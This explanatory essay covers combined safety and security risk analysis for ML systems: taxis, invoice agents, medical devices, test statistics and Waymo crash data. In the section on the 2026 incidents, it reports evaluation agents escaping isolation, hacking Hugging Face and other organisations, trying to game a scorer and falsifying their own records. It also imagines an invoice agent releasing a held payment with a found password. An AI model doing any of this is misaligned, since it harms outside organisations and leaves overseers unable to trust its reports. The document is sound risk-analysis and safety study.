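A driverless taxi company could reduce the risk of hitting undetected pedestrians by making its taxis stop for any object that might be a person. Safety engineers would like the change because it would replace some fatal collisions with needless stops. But a prankster with a coat on a broomstick could then stop a taxi at will, and a few pranksters could block the road to a hospital. If separate teams analyse accidents and attacks, nobody may notice this problem until the taxis are on the street.

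Weaknesses can also go unaddressed when the two teams don't share their findings. Suppose the safety team finds that the detector misses people in white capes when the sun is low, and accepts this because the two conditions rarely coincide. The security team would have asked whether somebody could make them coincide, but it never hears about the finding.

### One weakness in two lists

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) put accidents and attacks into one catalogue when other catalogues covered only one or the other. It lists eleven intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" on its own. Seven of the eleven attacks involve no unauthorised access in the traditional technical sense.

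The catalogue sorts failures by who caused them, so the same weakness can appear under both intentional and unintentional failures. An attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image can change the model's result from normal to abnormal, and a cheap scanner that produces noisy images could accidentally have the same effect. The distinction helps a hospital decide after an incident whether to call the police or the manufacturer, but it is less useful beforehand because both failures come from the model's sensitivity to noise. The repairs may still differ, because training on randomly noisy images could make the model reliable with the cheap scanner but leave it vulnerable to noise designed to mislead it.

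### Measures that work against each other

Suppose that stopping for every doubtful object raises the number of needless stops from one to six per taxi per week. The company can measure this in test drives and may accept six short stops in exchange for fewer missed pedestrians. But test drives don't show how many more stops people will provoke once they learn that a doubtful object makes the taxi stop. Activists in San Francisco have already provoked stops with traffic cones.

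If both teams review the change, they might still have the taxi brake but shorten the stop. After braking, the taxi would send its camera picture to the control room, where an employee would let it drive round the coat on the broomstick. The prank would then delay the passengers by perhaps a minute. But the control room can't handle requests from fifty taxis at once, so the security team would also have to plan for a coordinated prank.

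Similar conflicts can arise with other measures:

| Measure | What it protects against | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software holds transfers to changed accounts until someone has telephoned the supplier | Theft | Someone sends false change requests for 200 suppliers, and genuine invoices go unpaid |
| The control room can stop every taxi with one command | A fault that affects the whole fleet | Someone who steals access to the command stops 150 taxis at once, some of them on fast roads |
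| The company installs security updates on the day they appear | Attacks on known flaws | An update changes the timing of the braking software, which engineers tested in the old version |
| The agent keeps a full record of e-mails and payments | Accidents whose cause nobody can find | A thief who copies the record gets every supplier's bank details |

The company might still want all four measures. To find such problems early, the safety team can ask what would happen if a security measure activated by mistake, and the security team can ask what someone could gain by triggering a safety measure on purpose.

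### Rating five weaknesses twice

Car engineers already have separate procedures for accidents and attacks. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, rates severity, exposure and controllability. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, starts from assets, the things worth protecting. For each asset, analysts describe how an attacker could compromise it, then rate the attack's impact and feasibility (how easily someone could carry it out). The two ratings give a risk level, and the analysts decide whether to reduce or accept the risk.

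Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combine the two procedures for neural networks that interpret a car's camera images. Both analyses start from the same description of the system. They then run side by side and end in safety goals on one side and decisions about threats on the other. Pavlitska and colleagues apply them to five weaknesses:

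| Weakness | Hazard | Threat | Feasibility of attack | Risk from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network misses objects in conditions it did not meet in training | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | Medium | High |
| Inefficiency | The network responds too late for the car to brake or steer | Rapid scene changes, such as flickering lights, slow the network | Medium | Medium |
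| Lack of explainability | Developers can't find failure modes because they can't trace decisions | Someone causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | The network reports obstacles that can't exist, and the car swerves or brakes | Someone inserts an object with an unrealistic shape | Low | Medium |
| Lack of robustness | Crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed detection | Three scenarios, described below | Medium or high | High |

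In the hazard analysis, lack of robustness gets the worst controllability rating, C3, because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. The resulting safety goal is that the network should withstand manipulation of its sensor inputs and surroundings. The threat analysis splits the same weakness into three scenarios:

- Someone places a crafted object in the scene to disturb the camera data. Feasibility is medium, because the attacker needs physical access.
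- Someone adds manipulated images to the training data. Feasibility is high, because Pavlitska and colleagues consider this easy.
- Someone puts a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. Feasibility is medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

All three get a high risk level. The split is useful because the remedies differ, which a single safety goal conceals. Training the network on examples of attacks might help against the object and the sticker, but it would do little against someone who corrupts the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues propose monitoring the data set to counter that threat.

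The example also shows how easily reasoning about accidents gets mixed up with reasoning about attacks. Its hazard for lack of robustness already mentions crafted inputs, so an accidental version, such as a peeling advertisement that happens to confuse the network, gets no separate rating. For poor generalisation, feasibility is rated medium because the input is rare. Rarity makes an accident less likely but gives little protection against someone who deliberately puts an unfamiliar object on the road.

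Two of the goals also conflict. The safety goal for generalisation is to detect objects in situations the network has never seen, while a security goal for plausibility is to reject implausible inputs. A woman carrying a mattress across the road may look both new and implausible. A company that pursued each goal separately might train its detector to detect her and then add a filter that discards the detection.

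Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or the views of several experts. A company should therefore copy the procedure but not the ratings.

### Following false data through a medical device

STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions even where every part works, has an extension for attacks called STPA-Sec. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, describe its five steps and use a system for managing diabetes as an example. In this system, a meter measures a patient's blood sugar every few minutes and sends the reading to a phone. The phone passes it to a trained model on a server, which predicts the insulin dose, and a pump or the patient then delivers it. The five steps might go as follows:

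1. *Losses.* The patient suffers injury or dies.
2. *Hazards.* The dose does not match the patient's blood sugar.
3. *Control actions.* The model orders a dose.
4. *Unsafe circumstances.* The model orders a normal dose while the true blood sugar is much lower than the reading.
5. *Constraints.* The pump must not deliver a large dose unless a second measurement agrees with the first.

The analysts also have to explain how the reading could be wrong. An attacker might alter it between the meter and the phone, on the phone, or between the phone and the server. A worn sensor could also produce the same wrong number. In either case the model may work as intended, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. The constraint on the pump would help in both cases, provided the second measurement doesn't come through the same phone.

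*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that accidents and attacks often both start with the data a system receives. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of accident reports on medical devices with trained models, in which over 80% of the events involved problems with acquiring data. They also reviewed 15 such devices and the known vulnerabilities of the equipment connected to them, and judged that an attacker could feed false data to 11 of the devices. For more than 65% of approved devices, the published summaries either gave no information on how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method that Mitra and colleagues consider inadequate. Patients and hospitals often choose the meter or camera that supplies the data, so the model's manufacturer may not know which equipment will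 be used.

Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool that automates much of the search. It reads a device's documents, looks up known vulnerabilities in the technologies it finds and prompts a language model to write attack scenarios. In tests on five approved devices, every technology it reported was present, but only 63.2% of the retrieved vulnerabilities were relevant. A language model rated the attack scenarios 95.3% accurate. These figures don't measure how much the tool missed. It retrieves only the ten most recent entries for each search term and can't find unpublished vulnerabilities.

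### Frequencies and chosen moments

The hardest problem in a joint analysis is that attackers choose when to act, so engineers cannot estimate how often attacks happen as they can for accidents. In the example of the white capes, suppose the sun is low during 3% of the taxi's operating time and one pedestrian in 200 wears such a cape. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide in 0.03 × 0.005 = 0.00015 of encounters, or about one in 6,700. This is a reasonable estimate for accidents. It is meaningless for an attack in which someone who knows about the weakness hands out white capes before an evening football match on a west-facing street.

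The ratings in ISO 26262 have the same limitation. For a hazard that can kill and that nobody can control, the standard requires only ASIL A if the dangerous situation is very rare (E1), but ASIL D if it is common (E4). A saboteur may be able to make the rare situation common temporarily. The threat analysis can then show that the weakness needs attention, even though the hazard analysis gave it a low priority.

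A feasibility rating describes how hard an attack would be if somebody tried it. It doesn't assume that attacks occur at random, and it isn't a probability. Throwing a stone at a car from a bridge is very easy, but it rarely happens. A difficult attack may become common once somebody sells a tool for it. Analysts therefore can't add a "medium" feasibility rating to an accident rate, or treat a high risk in TARA as equivalent to ASIL D.

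They can sometimes compare the two by calculating how many attacks it would take to do as much damage as accidents. Let *n* be the number of invoices a year, *p* the share that the agent pays wrongly by accident and *ℓ* the average loss from such an error. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds and *L* the loss if it does. Attacks then cost more than accidents when the number of attempts a year exceeds

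*n* · *p* · *ℓ* / (*s* · *L*).

The invoice agent handles 400 invoices a day, or 146,000 a year, and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If the company recovers most of the money and loses $200 each time, accidents cost it $29,200 a year. A thief with a 30% chance of taking $40,000 costs it $12,000 per attempt on average, so theft costs more than accidents if there are more than about 2.4 attempts a year. Managers may not know whether to expect five attempts a year or fifty, but theft is the larger problem in both cases.

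Records of past attacks can narrow the range of estimates. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that analysts of computer crime have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data for their estimates. But the effect of a fix is harder to predict for attacks than for accidents. If badly scanned attachments cause half of the agent's accidental errors, reading attachments more reliably could remove that half. Blocking attachments may not stop the thieves who use them, even if that is half of all thieves, because they can write in the body of the e-mail instead.

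### Separate teams, shared findings

These differences are one reason to keep the two analyses separate but coordinated. The usual reference for this approach is IEC TR 63069, a technical report on industrial automation from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The analyses also need different skills, since someone who can calculate the failure rate of a brake may know little about thieves. A newly published attack can suddenly make a threat analysis obsolete, and a company would not want to reapprove its whole hazard analysis each time, when facts such as braking distance stay the same for years. Keeping the analyses separate also lets suppliers and inspectors read the hazard analysis without seeing a detailed list of untreated attack routes, which would help an attacker.

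Separate safety and security teams work only if someone organises the exchange between them. They need a common description of the system, as in the method of Pavlitska and colleagues. The security team should consider whether someone could cause each hazard deliberately, and the safety team should consider whether each threat could happen by accident. Each team also has to review the other's protective measures and reopen the matching entry in its own analysis when the other team finds something new. For a small company with one invoice agent, two teams would be excessive, and a single group could work through one STPA diagram twice, once for accidents and once for attacks. The taxi company already has braking specialists and network specialists, so it gains more from keeping two teams.

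Either arrangement assumes that the analysts can tell an accident from an attack. That becomes difficult when a system exceeds its authority without an outsider telling it to. Suppose the accounts manager tells the invoice agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. One transfer is on hold because the supplier's bank account has changed. The agent finds an employee's password in an old e-mail and uses it to release the payment. Nobody manipulated the agent, but an employee who did the same would face an investigation.

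### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or, in most cases, each other, and it had tested this isolation. To measure what the models could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests.

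The agents got past the isolation, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The figures are approximate because the investigators had only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

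Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public data set. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. One of its teams had seen early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant those signs were.

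OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had noticed. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had not set out to attack.

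In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the delay of about three months in detecting the earliest of these cases. Anthropic also reported a fourth case, from January 2026, which it had found in August among records that its first search had missed. A much wider search afterwards found no others as severe.

### Hazard or insider threat?

Anthropic at first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. A later Anthropic assessment called those faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The company regretted having made strong claims about the models' beliefs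 based only on what the models had written.

To test those claims, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they received. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it received hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped during the original incident after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Better instructions might therefore have prevented some of the attacks, but an analyst couldn't rely on them. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so accidental access doesn't explain all of the unauthorised actions.

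Siva Kumar and colleagues would probably have classified much of this as unintentional failure. Their catalogue puts reward hacking in that category, meaning cases where a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) took a similar view, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Hugging Face had to respond to an intrusion whatever the agents' purpose was, so the same event was both an accident in OpenAI's tests and an attack on Hugging Face. Other companies' threat models now need to include agents that attack without a grudge or any expectation of profit, and that may target a system containing nothing a thief would want.

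Treating such behaviour as a hazard helps the developer because it directs attention to conditions that engineers can change. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Checking beforehand that tasks are solvable, and rewarding an agent for stopping when they aren't, would remove one of the causes. Carlucci and colleagues, who applied STPA to programming agents inside an AI company, define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition doesn't mention the agents' motives. One of the hazards they identify is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities, which fits OpenAI's tests well.

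Engineers can also improve hazard analysis by running the same agent in the same situation many times, which is impossible with a dishonest employee. Anthropic simulated its most serious incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Nobody knows how close these rates are to those in a real system.

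Unlike an ordinary hazard, an agent may look for a way round a barrier. After OpenAI rebuilt the system its agents had used to communicate, the agents were exchanging messages again within days. METR found that they had also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records it examined contained small falsifications. An engineer who tests a barrier against random faults will overestimate its strength against such agents, and one who relies on their records may miss part of what they did. Security specialists know these problems from insider threats, in which people misuse their legitimate access. They respond by giving each person as little access as possible, requiring a second person for important actions and keeping records where the person concerned can't change them.

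The comparison with a dishonest employee has limits. Agents don't fear dismissal or have debts that a background check could reveal. They also didn't all behave alike, although many ran on the same model. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, while another hesitated and then continued after a fellow agent gave it permission without the authority to do so. In its own cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. Treating every agent as a conspirator could lead a company to look for hidden motives and miss that the assigned task was impossible. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask both whether agents deceived people or colluded and whether a particular part of the training produced the behaviour.

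An analyst can decide how to contain an agent without first determining its intent. Hazard analysis is better for finding the conditions in which an agent exceeds its authority, and a threat model is better for deciding how strong the barriers must be. Which to use depends on what the system can do. A pedestrian detector can't search for a way round the emergency brake, so its errors are hazards unless an outsider causes them. The invoice agent can read e-mails, try passwords and make hundreds of attempts overnight. The company should therefore write a threat model that treats the agent as the attacker and lists its goal (no overdue invoices by Friday), its knowledge, its access and the number of attempts it can make.

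For the payment hold, this means the agent must not be able to change the rule, the list of confirmed accounts or the record of who confirmed them. The company can test this by giving the agent an overdue invoice that it has no permitted way to pay, and observing whether it reports the problem or looks for another way to pay it. Before the test, someone other than the agent has to check that the bank connection is off.

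## Acceptable risk and what testing can show

If the invoice agent passes the overdue-invoice test a hundred times in a row, the company still has to decide whether that is enough. That depends on how much residual risk it will accept. Since no safeguard makes this risk zero, somebody has to set a threshold and then work out how much testing would show that the system is below it.

### Four thresholds

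The principle that a risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, comes from British workplace law. Whoever is responsible for a risk has to keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The British safety regulator also sets a rough upper limit. Other people's activities should not expose a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a year, however much it would cost to reduce the risk.

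UN rules for automated vehicles set the benchmark as *no worse than a competent human*, which depends on which humans are counted. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that ordinary crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. These rates reflect how people actually drive, which is worse than they could. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger as a stricter benchmark in some of its own assessments.

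ISO 26262 defines safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*, and Waymo states this as its goal. A risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances. The definition gives no numerical limit, so developers have to set acceptance criteria for each kind of hazard and defend them.

In aviation, the worse a failure's effects, the rarer it must be. For large passenger aircraft, a failure with minor effects is allowed about once in 1,000 flight hours, a major one once in 100,000, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

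The four can disagree about the same system. Suppose a driverless fleet replaces every human driver in a city district. It halves the number of deaths over ten years, but it is bad at recognising wheelchair users:

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 4,000 wheelchair users | 2 | 5 |
| Deaths among everyone else | 18 | 5 |
| All deaths | 20 | 10 |
| A wheelchair user's yearly risk | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

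Under ALARP, the fleet fails because a risk of one in 8,000 is above the British ceiling. Without the ceiling, the result would depend on what a fix would cost. If spending $2 million on training images and slower driving near clinics would prevent the three extra deaths, the company would have to spend it. If the only fix were a $500 million redesign, the fleet could probably keep operating unchanged.

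The fleet passes a comparison with human drivers on total deaths, but by a smaller margin if those drivers are sober. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, states that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If sober drivers would have avoided all of those crashes, they would have killed about 12 people in the district, compared with the fleet's 10. But for wheelchair users alone, the fleet is worse than even the average driver, so whether it passes depends on whether the rule applies to the total or to each group.

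"Unreasonable risk" leaves the decision to judgement, though a regulator would at least have to give reasons. One regulator might reject the fleet because the company knows who bears the extra risk and those people never agreed to it, while another might accept it because it saves ten lives.

The fleet would fail on the aviation scale, even though that scale doesn't take into account who dies. At 25 miles an hour, the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals one death every 3.7 million hours. A fleet with half that rate would kill someone every 7.3 million hours, about 140 times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows. Applying that limit to road traffic would keep the more dangerous human drivers on the road. Airlines don't face this problem, because the aircraft that a new design replaces already meet the limit.

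A company could limit total deaths and also require that no identifiable group be worse off than before. This would catch the wheelchair problem, but each requirement needs its own evidence, and evidence about a small group takes longer to collect.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the unknown chance that a system fails on one decision. If tests are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

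(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three in 10,000. The tests therefore can't rule out 30 failures a day in a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, though its true rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass all 10,000 tests less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

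To show that the same system fails at most once a year, its developers would need about 110 million clean tests. If some tests fail, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound | With 10,000 tests and 100,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30 a day |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47 a day |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63 a day |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78 a day |

The invoice company might adopt a scale like aviation's and allow a late payment once in 100 invoices, but a bankrupting loss only once in 100 million. It could check the first limit within a day, since 400 invoices without a late payment give an upper bound of 0.75% on the late-payment rate. Checking the second would take 300 million invoices without a bankrupting loss, or about 2,000 years of work.

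### Miles and hours

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, then *n* miles without a failure give confidence *C* = 1 − *Rⁿ* that the car is at least that reliable, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *R* is 0.9999999891, and 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

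Driving that distance without killing anyone would show only that the cars are no worse than the average American driver. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure a similar death rate to within 20%. The test would have to continue until the cars had killed about 96 people, or (1.96/0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than average.

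*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles by using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which was calculated without the normal distribution. Kalra and Paddock also limited the normal approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures.

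Software researchers had met the same obstacle decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Testing could be shorter if separate teams wrote several versions that voted, and the versions' failure rates could be multiplied. But multiplying the rates assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could test this assumption precisely enough either.

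In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer should be in a system that has run for *t* hours without failure. If the observer had no strong opinion beforehand, the chance of another *s* hours without failure is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only about one half. Much more confidence would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works. Engineers know far less about how a neural network works than they did about the hand-written programs of 1993.

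### What driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. They drove it as a commercial service, after the company had already decided that they were safe enough. Two recent analyses compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
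|---|---|---|
| Who did the study | The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund | The operator |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Baseline | Police-reported crashes over 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, without freeways | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where the taxis drive |
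| Crashes that people would report to the police | 68% fewer (95% interval: 60 to 75%) | |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% fewer (68 to 89%) | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | | 95% fewer |

The main difficulty is deciding which crashes to count. Until 2025, the US government required operators to report any physical contact, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of them to the police, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo taxis. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the taxis.

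Waymo instead adjusts the human figures, using a method that follows peer-reviewed work such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the baseline to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without this adjustment, the baseline would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment alone doesn't explain the reduction.

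Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. A difference this large can be convincing even with so few crashes.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human-driven car, which may be old or have a distracted driver. They say the comparison mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study partly answers this objection by comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational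 Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent of the company.

The same article quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that aggregate figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. Waymo's results do differ widely by type of crash. Its taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Risks to small groups are harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Cyclists might therefore have faced less than half the usual risk or more than three times as much. Waymo's larger data set has 9 cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 65. Both studies treat pedestrians as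 one group, so neither could reveal a problem with wheelchair users.

Neither study shows whether the taxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the taxis' 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, human drivers would also have no fatal crashes over 50 million miles about one time in three. Waymo says its later total is still too small for a finding on deaths.

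The later miles also included at least one death. *Data*, a news report from Arizona, describes one in the federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. If this were the only fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 4.7 divided by that distance, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles. That is lower than the 2.2 for human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, but higher than the 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used for the whole country. A second fatal crash would raise the bound to 2.3, above both. The conclusion therefore depends on the baseline, on whether there is even one more fatal crash, and on whether to count a death that the taxi probably didn't cause.

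These results also apply to only one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. It instead compares the mix of crash types for all operators, which doesn't measure how often any of them crash. Teoh and colleagues want the government to make mileage reports compulsory. They also caution that a lower crash rate than humans have doesn't make a fleet "safe".

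### When the arithmetic stops applying

The rule of three assumes that inputs in use resemble the test inputs, that errors are independent, that the system stays the same and that nobody is trying to make it fail. Each of these assumptions can be false.

Suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 clean tests involved a supplier with a foreign bank account. With so few tests, the upper bound on the failure rate for those suppliers is 26%. If the company expands abroad and foreign accounts rise to 5% of its 100,000 daily decisions, the upper bound on failures rises from 30 a day to about 1,300, even though the system and its test record haven't changed.

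Errors that occur together make a test look larger than it is. A taxi company might test its detector on 10,000 camera images, with 100 images from each of 100 street scenes. If the detector either finds the pedestrian in every image of a scene or misses them in all of them, the company has effectively run only 100 independent tests. If it misses no pedestrians, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is then about 3%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent images.

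When a system is updated, evidence from earlier versions may not apply to the new one. Developers usually repair a model after it fails a test, then run the test again. Strictly, the count of clean tests then restarts at zero, because the repair might have caused new errors elsewhere. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the next version. Waymo says it assesses each new version separately before release.

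### Random tests and chosen inputs

Of these assumptions, the last fails most completely, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Let *D*(*x*) be the chance that input *x* turns up in a test, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the system fails on it. Random testing estimates the average failure rate, the sum of *D*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) over all inputs. An attacker looks for an input with a high *f*(*x*), however small *D*(*x*) is. Suppose one sentence always makes the agent pay the wrong account. A thief who knows the sentence succeeds with the first e-mail. But if it would appear by chance in only one e-mail in a trillion, it adds just 10⁻¹² to the average failure rate, and even ten billion random tests would probably miss it.

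Such differences between inputs exist even when nobody is searching for them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. They then estimated how often other models would give a harmful answer. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the small model Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rewording, roughly two million times higher. Adaptive attackers can try far more than 25 rewordings.

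A company needs separate evidence for accidents and attacks. Random tests can support a claim about how the system handles ordinary e-mails from suppliers, but a claim about how it handles attacks by thieves requires adaptive testing.

### Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

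Sampling every request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a statistical technique called importance sampling:

1. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common.
2. They collect answers from the unsafe version, and another model judges which of them are harmful.
3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.
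4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of answers.

For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would most likely produce no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy.

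The method requires access to the model's parameters, which the invoice company doesn't have if it rents its model. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mislabels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, an estimate of one in a million is meaningless. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 direct samples, which can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. They also tested only single answers, whereas a wrong payment may follow a long exchange with a supplier. They suggest simulating the other party to the conversation, but haven't tried it.

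*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of requests to forecast the worst case among many more. It estimates the probability *p* that each sampled request produces a certain harmful behaviour, then converts *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to a much larger number of requests.

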